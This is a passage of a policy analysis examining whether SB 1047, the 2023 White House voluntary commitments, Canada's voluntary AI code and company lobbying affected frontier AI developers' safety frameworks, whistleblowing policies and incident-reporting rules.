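Shared wording between the bill and developers' safety frameworks can reveal an influence that their dates don't show. Under SB 1047, a court would have judged whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and whether the developer had taken reasonable care. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks published by March 2025 instead set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

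The frameworks from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta resemble earlier company policies and the Seoul text more than they resemble the bill. Microsoft rated dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels OpenAI had used. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is very similar to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and no safeguard could reduce the risk, which is close to the promise companies made at Seoul.

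Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and SB 1047 similarly excluded harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere. But Meta let anyone download many of its models, so it had a reason unrelated to the bill to count only the danger that a model added.

The closest match to SB 1047 is xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025). It said xAI would "temporarily fully shut down" a system if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. Employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation. The company might redact what it published but give full versions to government agencies. These provisions all have counterparts in SB 1047, and a shutdown procedure has little obvious commercial purpose.

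xAI's draft only partly matched SB 1047. The bill's shutdown requirement covered the training of a model and all the copies the developer controlled, while xAI promised only to pause "the relevant system". The draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the bill's definition was mass casualties or $500 million. The draft also left out the bill's yearly outside audits and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

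The similarities may instead come from advice given by Dan Hendrycks. He founded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and Elon Musk endorsed the bill. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hendrycks was also Musk's safety adviser at xAI. If he recommended the same measures to a legislator and to the company, xAI might have written much the same draft even if Wiener had never introduced the bill.

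The draft also changed little in practice. It applied only to models that xAI had not yet started developing, and many of its test thresholds were placeholders with examples. xAI promised an updated version within three months, but AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that the update took six months and that xAI never implemented the draft.

The evidence is much clearer when a company writes for an actual law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, refers to that law by its official name and uses its definition of catastrophic risk. None of the frameworks from February 2025 has such a direct link to SB 1047, although a company would have had little reason to cite a failed bill.

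### Whistleblowing

OpenAI changed its whistleblowing rules in several ways during 2024. Some of the changes resemble what SB 1047 would have required, but each had a more immediate cause.

OpenAI's anonymous whistleblower hotline came first. The company listed it among its governance improvements in March 2024, when the board announced the results of an outside law firm's investigation into its brief removal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. SB 1047 had been introduced only a month before the announcement and had not yet had its hearing in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The hotline opened in April.

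In May, journalists revealed the terms of OpenAI's secrecy agreements, causing a scandal. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and those who broke the promise stood to lose all their vested equity, according to a letter to Altman from Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress. OpenAI said the same month that it would not enforce the terms and would remove them from its exit documents. The speed of the reversal suggests that OpenAI acted out of embarrassment and in response to its staff's anger, since nothing in California's legislature required a decision that week.

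In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter (Whistleblower Network News, *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*, 2024). They wanted AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence concerns about risk, and to let staff raise such concerns anonymously with boards and regulators. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow because these focused on illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated (The Financial Gazette, *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*). SB 1047 would have closed part of that gap.

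Federal law was a more immediate threat to OpenAI than SB 1047. Whistleblowers complained to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. On 1 August, Republican senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the complaint. If the whistleblowers were right, OpenAI was already breaking the law and had to fix its agreements whatever happened to the bill.

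In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI, an organisation that campaigns for such policies. Newsom had already vetoed the bill, so OpenAI did not publish the policy to influence his decision.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) did not follow SB 1047 closely. It told employees that they could go to the SEC and two federal employment agencies, but it covered state agencies only in general terms and did not name the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the two officials named in the bill. Its examples of AI safety concerns were violations of laws, regulations or company policies, whereas the bill would also have protected staff who reported a serious danger that broke no rule. The bill would have required monthly updates for people who used the internal channel, but OpenAI said only that it might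 give them feedback, case by case.

OpenAI changed most of this after SB 53 became law. Its *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, names the new law and mentions the Attorney General's hotline. The policy has a separate category for safety concerns that involve no misconduct, and it promises an update on reports of misconduct within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. These changes suggest that OpenAI did not write its 2024 policy with SB 1047 in mind.

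Anthropic released a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework some time after OpenAI published its own, according to AIWI. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws that contained whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The lobbying makes it less likely that the companies were preparing to comply early, though a company can oppose a legal duty and still adopt a similar practice.

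### What the people involved said

The most direct claim that SB 1047 affected companies comes from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he said that the debate had forced major AI labs "to get specific on the protections they can provide". He did not name any companies or protections. The labs had to explain their safety practices to argue about the bill, so his claim could be true even if none of them changed those practices.

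Wiener also had a reason to make the defeat look worthwhile. A few weeks earlier, he had been trying to make the bill look modest. He called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Both statements could be accurate, since a company can make a vague commitment and later have to spell it out. But his earlier statement, which other supporters of the bill also made, fits the dates of the frameworks better.

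The bill's three co-sponsors also responded to the veto, and spoke about the movement the bill had inspired, the tech industry's power and the danger of trusting companies. None said that SB 1047 had led a developer to adopt a safety practice. This is only weak evidence that the bill had no such effect, because campaigners whose bill had just been vetoed would not want to suggest that companies were already doing what it required.

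Testimony from inside the companies would be more valuable, particularly from someone who had worked on a framework. *California's AI Act Vetoed* reports that 37 employees of leading AI developers supported the bill, but their support shows only that they wanted the law. There still seems to be no credible account of a company changing a specific practice because of SB 1047.

### Findings by provision

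METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a planned release, and seven set conditions for halting development. These commitments concern whether to go ahead with a new model, so they differ from SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to switch off models already in use. Of the later frameworks in the table, only xAI's draft has wording close to that requirement.

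Ten of the twelve frameworks included some form of internal or external oversight, but most of it was far looser than a yearly outside compliance audit with a published report. Under the Seoul text, companies were asked only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all".

Incident reporting is not among the nine common elements METR identified. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed only to "work toward information sharing". xAI promised in its draft to notify the authorities immediately of an imminent threat of serious harm, but that would not cover, for example, a theft of model weights that nobody had yet misused.

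| Provision | What developers had done by February 2025 | Likely effect of SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocol | Eight leading companies had published a framework | Small at most. Two came before the bill, and the Seoul deadline better explains the four after the veto |
| Full shutdown | xAI had drafted a narrower version | Possible at xAI, though a shared adviser could explain it |
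| Yearly outside audits | Most frameworks mentioned oversight in general terms | No clear effect |
| 72-hour incident reports | No common practice of this kind | None visible |
| Whistleblower protection | OpenAI had opened a hotline, dropped its restrictive exit terms and published its policy | Minor at most. The board's review, staff protests, press coverage and the SEC complaint are better explanations |
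| Security against theft | Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered it | Unknown, because the work itself is mostly hidden |
| Penalties | Nothing that a company could adopt early | None separate from the other provisions |

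## Voluntary commitments made while a law was in prospect

Companies sometimes respond to a possible law by making a public promise, often at a government's request. Unlike anticipatory compliance, in which a company prepares to obey the law, a promise may end up replacing the law. The promise also formally still stands if the bill fails permanently, when preparing to comply would no longer serve a purpose.

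Governments usually present voluntary commitments as a stopgap until the law is ready. But a commitment can also make the law seem less urgent, which would suit a company trying to forestall legislation. In 2023 the American and Canadian governments each obtained commitments from AI companies and said they wanted legislation to follow. Neither has since passed the general AI law then in prospect.

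### What the White House commitments covered

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers needed to run a model, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They would also publish what their systems could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.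 The last two commitments, to research AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, were much vaguer.

The July promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already released, so they did not apply to a new model that merely matched GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the best one each company had itself produced.

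The companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the July text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same clause. If no such regulations arrive, the promises never expire. But the clause doesn't specify whose regulations count or how strict they must be, so a weak law could end a stronger promise. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report on their testing but not to watermark content, so a developer could argue either way about whether that law has replaced its promises.

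### The hearings and the licensing proposal

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that developers made these commitments after several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House. It cites three Senate Judiciary Committee hearings, but only the first, on 16 May 2023, came before the July announcement. At that hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that a new agency should license the most capable models. The second hearing came four days after the announcement, and the third on the day the next eight companies signed.

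Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the hearings, published their framework on 8 September. Besides licensing, it proposed letting people sue AI companies for harm. The framework came too late to explain the July promises. It might have encouraged the September signatories, but they announced their commitments only four days later, so they were probably already negotiating when it was published. Licensing would also have mattered little to a company like Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models.

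The White House put more immediate pressure on the companies. It had called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May, before the first of the three hearings. It was also preparing an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress. Biden issued the order that autumn, and it imposed reporting requirements on systems more advanced than any that then existed.

Biden's officials did not offer the promises as a substitute for legislation. In July they said that AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", in a statement reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. In September they called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said they would keep pursuing bipartisan legislation. So they were not offering the kind of bargain that Halfteck described, and they could not have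 promised that Congress would hold off on legislating.

The companies said less about what they expected. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described the announcement as part of the company's "ongoing collaboration" with governments and others. But all the signatories accepted a text that described the promises as a step towards a legal regime for generative AI. This is slight evidence that they weren't trying to prevent a law, although a company with that aim would be unlikely to announce it.

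Outside experts mostly worried about enforcement. The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding rules. The promises did have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deception, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

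### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to all sixteen signatories. They used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

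The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | What helps to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Companies that made no audio or visual models passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen described their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them |
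| Research on societal risks | 55% | The wording was so vague that modest steps earned credit |
| Information sharing | 53% | All sixteen belonged to a government-run consortium, but only two had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Testing by internal and external teams | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the test on helping citizens understand AI |
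| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies published nothing that qualified |

Weight security has two averages because Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about Palantir. Palantir scores zero in the lower average and full marks in the higher one. Weight security is the weakest item by either average.

It is also the item on which public evidence is least useful. Developers have a strong commercial reason to prevent theft of their models and a good reason not to publish how they do it, so a low score may reflect secrecy more than neglect. The low score on reporting flaws is more troubling. A scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses in a company's models only works if they know about it, so if researchers can't find one, it probably doesn't exist or doesn't work well.

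In September 2024 Salesforce's chief ethics officer, Paula Goldman, said that signing Canada's voluntary code had encouraged the company to step up adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave Salesforce zero for testing, because they found no company document that met their criteria and did not count press reports. Either the testing was less extensive than Goldman implied or the scoring missed real work. Even a high score shows only that a company published an adequate description of what it does.

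However accurately the study measured compliance, it could not show that the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and leaves out companies that never signed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish their evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was closer to what the commitments required, in which case much of the score reflects the kind of company that signed first.

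The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is more plausibly a result of the commitments. One commitment asked companies to set up or join a body for sharing safety standards and information about risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum the month they signed. They may have been planning it already, but it matches the commitment unusually closely. The forum's six members at the end of 2024 were also the six highest scorers, though these were large companies with more staff to write and publish safety documents.

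The scores stop three weeks before President Trump took office. He rescinded Biden's executive order but left the companies' commitments in place. A second study with the same questions could show whether practices faded after the White House lost interest in them. If they did, that would be much better evidence that political pressure had sustained them.

### Canada's bridge to a law that lapsed

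Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) had been before Parliament for fifteen months when the government launched a voluntary code for generative AI on 27 September 2023. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) called the code "a critical bridge" to the time when AIDA would come into force. The government's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* told companies to expect AIDA's regulations on general-purpose systems to cover similar issues. Companies that signed could therefore treat the code as practice for the law.

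On paper, the code went further than the White House commitments. The Government of Canada (2023) called on developers of widely available systems to have third parties audit the systems before release and to describe the types of training data they had used. It also called on developers of all advanced generative systems to keep a database of reported incidents.

But nobody was responsible for checking any of this. A company running a system was supposed to report serious incidents to the system's developer, but neither had to tell the government. *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, criticised the lack of regular reporting to government about datasets. There is no Canadian equivalent of the Wang study, so it is unclear how many signatories commissioned an audit.

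The most important companies did not sign the code, including the makers of ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama, all of which the official guidance gives as examples of systems the code should cover. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign either. The signatories do include IBM and Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own large models. Many of the others mainly use or promote AI, including Mastercard, several research institutes and Quebec's regulator of real estate brokers.

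Google and Microsoft did join the European Union's AI Pact, another voluntary scheme, according to a Canadian Press report published by CKOM. By then the EU's AI Act was already law, while AIDA was stuck in committee. This fits the theory of legislative threats, since companies have more reason to sign when they believe the law is coming. A simpler explanation may be that the EU is a far larger market than Canada.

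The September 2024 report contains some of the few statements by signatories about the code's effects. Signatories other than Salesforce described little change. Diane Gutiw, a vice-president at the consulting company CGI, said the code overlapped heavily with principles the company already followed. Cohere's legal director, Kosta Starostin, said it gave companies a framework to rely on while they waited for AIDA. Mark Doble, who runs the legal software company Alexi, refused to sign and said the code added nothing meaningful to existing law. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, also refused, saying Canada did not need more "referees".

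Salesforce's statement is more specific than anything companies are known to have said about SB 1047. But Goldman credited the code rather than the bill behind it. Two weeks before the Canadian code appeared, Salesforce had also promised the White House that it would test its systems, so it is hard to know which promise affected its practices.

### What happened to the code after AIDA

After AIDA lapsed in January 2025, the code survived and for a short time continued to grow.

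| Date | Signatories | Stage of AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About a dozen | In committee |
| September 2024 | 30 | In committee |
| November 2024 | 40 | In committee |
| March 2025 | 46 | Lapsed two months earlier |
| June 2026 | 46 | No plan to revive it |

The Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) announced the last six signatories, including Intel and the bank CIBC, and a guide to help managers apply the code. Some of the six had probably decided to join before AIDA lapsed. The number of signatories then stayed the same for fifteen months. Companies may have lost interest because no law was coming, but Canada also held an election in April 2025, and the new government may have stopped recruiting.

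Officials changed how they described the code. A minister's briefing note from November 2024 (Government of Canada, *Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2024) still called it a bridge to AIDA. The equivalent note from June 2026 (Government of Canada, *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage*, 2026) omitted that description and cited the 46 signatories as evidence of commitment to responsible AI. That month, the outdated official guidance still said that Parliament was considering AIDA.

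A general AI law now looks unlikely in Canada. The law firm Miller Thomson concluded that the national strategy of June 2026 included no plan for one. The government is instead pursuing narrower bills on digital safety and privacy, according to Osler's *What Canada’s ambitious AI strategy means for business* (2026). In July, the government began asking the public how to improve access to information about AI systems' capabilities and limitations, as Global News' *Is it AI or human?* reported. Developers that signed the code had promised in 2023 to publish that information for their public systems, but the government evidently still thinks access needs improving.

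### Bought time or lost pressure

Legislative activity continued in both the United States and Canada soon after companies made their promises, which suggests that the promises did not remove the pressure for a law. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing seven weeks after the first White House commitments, and Biden issued his executive order that autumn. Two months after launching its code, the Canadian government proposed amendments to AIDA that made the bill's requirements and regulatory powers more specific.

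Other causes explain AIDA's failure better than the voluntary code does. In *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, Attard-Frost (2025) blames the bill's vague requirements, the lack of public involvement in drafting it, and a collapsing government. A parliamentary committee heard 137 witnesses and received 113 written briefs, many of them critical. Attard-Frost does not suggest that the voluntary code made legislators lose interest. Few AI bills get through Congress, so a licensing law would probably have failed even without the White House commitments.

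Companies had promised to follow some practices while lawmakers worked on binding ones, but the lawmakers did not finish. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* had warned that American legislation "may be a long time coming", and the commitments had no deadline that would have forced lawmakers to act. The promises were more useful in California, where supporters of SB 1047 cited them in the bill's defence.

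It is harder to rule out that voluntary codes slowly weaken the pressure to legislate. A government without a law can point to a code, as Canada's did in the 2026 briefing note, and this may make inaction easier to defend even if the code did not cause the bill to fail. Nachez, in *AI for Everyone*, notes that Canada's approach relies mostly on reputation and market pressure, since following the code does not count as complying with any AI law. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, went further and called developers' voluntary commitments the operative form of governance for the most capable systems. That understates the state laws and the EU's AI Act, but it fairly describes American federal policy for most of the period since 2023.

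Proposed AI laws in Britain and Australia have had no well-documented effect on any frontier developer's safety practices. The British government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, then delayed its bill. In the same year, Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and published a voluntary version alongside them. It later shelved the mandatory guardrails.

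## Lobbying: how companies changed the bills and used their own practices as an argument

When California proposed binding rules in 2024, the leading developers already had voluntary commitments and safety frameworks. Some used them to argue against a law, while Anthropic used its own to argue for a particular kind of law. Companies also asked for specific changes to the bills, so their letters can be compared with later versions. Lobbying clearly changed the bills, but it is much harder to find a safety practice that changed during the process.

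### Anthropic's first letter

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly committee that was about to consider SB 1047. The company did not support the bill as it stood, and promised its support only if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed.

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which would require frontier developers to have a safety plan, give the public honest information about how the plan worked, and give companies an incentive to make it effective. Anthropic thought the private sector didn't have enough incentive to manage catastrophic risks on its own. It had applied its own framework to two product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to spend $100 million training a model.

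Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement". The July version of the bill let the state sue for large penalties if a safety plan fell short of certain standards, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what those standards should be. Its leaders had spent months drafting its own framework, and the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic worried that a new state agency with no experience building such models might choose the wrong rules.

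Anthropic proposed letting companies decide what went into their plans. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

Lawsuits after a catastrophe are a limited deterrent because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If Halden, the fictional developer, is worth $10 billion, a $100 billion judgment would cost it no more than a $10 billion one, since either would ruin it. The threat of being sued therefore gives Halden no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

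Anthropic also wanted to remove criminal penalties, rules on pricing computing power, and a requirement that cloud companies check the identity of large customers. It asked the legislature to limit whistleblower protection to reports of false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it. With that change, the bill would not have protected an employee who reported a serious danger that the plan did not cover.

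### The August amendments

The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Senator Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). A bill's author rarely provides such direct evidence that a company influenced the bill's text.

| Anthropic's request | Result in the final bill |
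|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly adopted. Fines required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could seek a court order earlier |
| Let courts consider the quality of a safety plan | Adopted |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though another state agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Adopted |
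| Exempt cheaper modifications of existing models | Partly adopted, with a $10 million threshold |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Narrow whistleblower protection | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Not adopted |

Anthropic was not solely responsible for these changes. Investors had also attacked the perjury penalty, and Wiener had told an audience of startup founders in July that he was open to dropping the new agency. The clause on the quality of safety plans is better evidence of Anthropic's influence, because it closely follows a proposal in the company's letter and opponents who wanted to stop the bill had little reason to suggest it.

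On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the new version of SB 1047 was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. Anthropic argued that the bill would address three problems: some companies still had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It also expected companies to invest in the science of reducing risk because the bill tied liability to the quality of their plans.

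Anthropic thought the amendments had reduced the bill's burdens by removing most of the rigid enforcement. It still worried that the state could use its power over auditors to impose unnecessary rules, and that the Attorney General could go to court before any harm occurred. But it thought the remaining burdens were probably manageable if the state showed restraint.

Anthropic was bargaining over the bill's wording and could offer political support in return. Fortune (2024) reported that the company became more supportive after Wiener adopted several of its suggestions. Neither letter made the offer that the theory of forestalling would predict, which is a new safety practice in return for a weaker bill.

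### The case against SB 1047

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day that Anthropic gave its cautious approval. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because it had the expertise to handle threats such as biological weapons. OpenAI also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and could drive companies out of California. It supported three federal bills, which it described as backing a government safety institute, widening access to AI research resources and training workers. None of the bills, as described, would impose a safety duty on developers.

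Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of SB 1047 (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for national security risks. But OpenAI proposed no amendments, and its argument would have applied to almost any state law on frontier models.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta said there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill required, so companies would have to meet standards "that don't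 exist". Anthropic also said that standards were immature, but concluded that the bill should let companies choose their own tests.

Meta also had a special interest in open models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that developers would stop releasing these models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open development, shared Wiener's goal of responsible AI but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. Pluribus News reported that one of the August amendments was meant to exempt developers who adapt an open model for a specific use.

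Investors focused on startups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, because many had already raised more than that. It also pointed out that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold each year, so more models would soon exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The cost threshold partly addresses this objection, because the final bill would not have covered a model that passed 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million, which becomes possible as computing gets cheaper.

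Andreessen Horowitz also considered the bill unconstitutional, because it would burden trade between states and regulate companies outside California. The firm said that existing law already made the worst outcomes illegal, including the creation of biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Criminal law does apply to the people who commit those crimes, but it does much less to make developers take precautions against helping them, which SB 1047 was meant to do.

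The amendments won over few opponents. In a letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology industry association, a coalition of trade groups wrote on 23 August that the changes "fail to address the vast majority of the bill's core concerns". By the end, 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto only partly match the letters, so they do not show that this campaign caused it. He objected that SB 1047 covered large models whatever their use and ignored smaller ones that might be equally dangerous. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". The lobbying may still have affected him, since a governor does not have to list every reason for a veto.

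### From 72 hours to 15 days

The deadline for reporting safety incidents is a useful test of influence because it is a specific number. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for the deadline to be extended from 72 hours to 15 days, which it listed as a minor request. It said that, in its experience releasing models, a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract the people dealing with an incident than to help them.

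| Date | Bill | Deadline for most incidents |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | SB 1047, before the amendments | 72 hours |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | 72 hours |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature | 72 hours |
| July 2025 | SB 53, California's second attempt | 15 days |
| September 2025 | SB 53, as passed | 15 days |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act, with the governor's proposed changes | 15 days |
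| December 2025 | RAISE Act, as signed | 72 hours |

In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic complained that the amended SB 1047 still had "overly short notice periods", but the legislature passed the bill with the 72-hour deadline intact. A year later, Wiener's new bill set the deadline Anthropic had requested.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted the contrast with New York and asked whether a faster response was necessary. It kept the 15-day deadline but added a shorter one for emergencies. By September, the bill gave developers 24 hours to report an imminent threat to law enforcement, according to the committee's later analysis.

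Anthropic probably influenced the number. Wiener wrote both bills and received a copy of the July letter, and his spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had provided technical assistance on SB 53. Anthropic's request to narrow whistleblower protection also partly succeeded, since the second bill left out contractors.

But nobody involved has publicly explained where the 15 days came from. The committee's July analysis attributes a $100 million revenue threshold to Anthropic but gives no source for the deadline. The EU's AI Act also sets 15 days as the general limit for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, so either Wiener or Anthropic could have taken the number from there. After the veto, Wiener also had reason to soften his next bill regardless of what any one company wanted. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had made the later edits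 to SB 53, his staff said they were unable to answer.

In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her version included the 15-day deadline, City & State New York (2025) reported. After negotiations with the legislature, she signed a law with a 72-hour deadline, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

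New York's deadline gives companies more time than it seems to, because the 72 hours begin only when a company determines that an incident has occurred. Under SB 1047, they would have begun as soon as it learned of an incident or reasonably believed one had happened, as Inside Global Tech explained. Suppose Halden reasonably believes on 1 March that an incident has happened but confirms it only on 11 March. SB 1047 would have required a report by 4 March. New York's deadline would be 14 March, and California's would be 26 March if "discovering" an incident means confirming it.

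This evidence doesn't show how quickly developers handled incidents before the laws existed. Anthropic's request suggests that it found 72 hours impractical, but not that it changed its procedures because of SB 1047. If its lobbying did produce the 15-day rule, it affected safety practice by making a law that passed require less of developers.

### Existing practices as a reason not to legislate

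The argument that voluntary practices make a law unnecessary is roughly that leading developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities and understand the tests better than a state agency would. On this view, because testing methods change quickly, a law might force companies to keep using outdated ones and would then add costs without making anyone safer.

OpenAI came close to making this argument in its letter on SB 1047. The company said the White House commitments had "reinforced our existing practices" and helped standardise safety work across the industry. But it described the commitments as part of President Biden's executive order, which came three months after them and contained binding duties. This blurred the difference between voluntary commitments and binding rules, which was central to the dispute.

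Anthropic accepted much of the argument but drew the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that if most leading companies already had a safety plan, a law requiring one would add little to their burden and would reach the companies that had none. Wiener also argued that nobody could know who would run the companies in five years or what pressure they would face to make money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier in 2024, doubted that the company could be trusted to follow its own procedures even then. He told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval.

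Companies that cite their own practices also make it easier to defend a law that requires those practices. Wiener's office later presented SB 53 as a way to codify voluntary commitments and create a level playing field. A company that says it already follows a practice has to explain which additional requirement would cause harm. Anthropic did so in detail, while OpenAI mostly argued about who should regulate.

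Citing a safety practice in a lobbying letter does little to bind a company to it. Anthropic called safety plans "wet clay" and asked for the freedom to keep revising them, so its letter was hardly a promise to leave its own framework unchanged. OpenAI's letter did not name a specific test or threshold that anyone could later check. The Federal Trade Commission would also have a weak deception case if it relied on a general statement in a letter to a senator.

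OpenAI's whistleblowing rules are one of the few examples that outsiders could check. While SB 1047 was pending, a spokesperson said the company's policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local government agency. The policy OpenAI published that October did cover state agencies. OpenAI may have found it awkward to publish a narrower policy after that statement, though the SEC complaint had already given it a reason to be careful.

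OpenAI is a less encouraging example. Sam Altman suggested federal licensing to the Senate in May 2023, and fifteen months later OpenAI opposed a state bill that required no licence. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI objected only to state regulation. OpenAI faced no penalty for the apparent change. There seems to be no documented case of a regulator or court punishing a frontier developer for dropping a practice it had cited to lawmakers.

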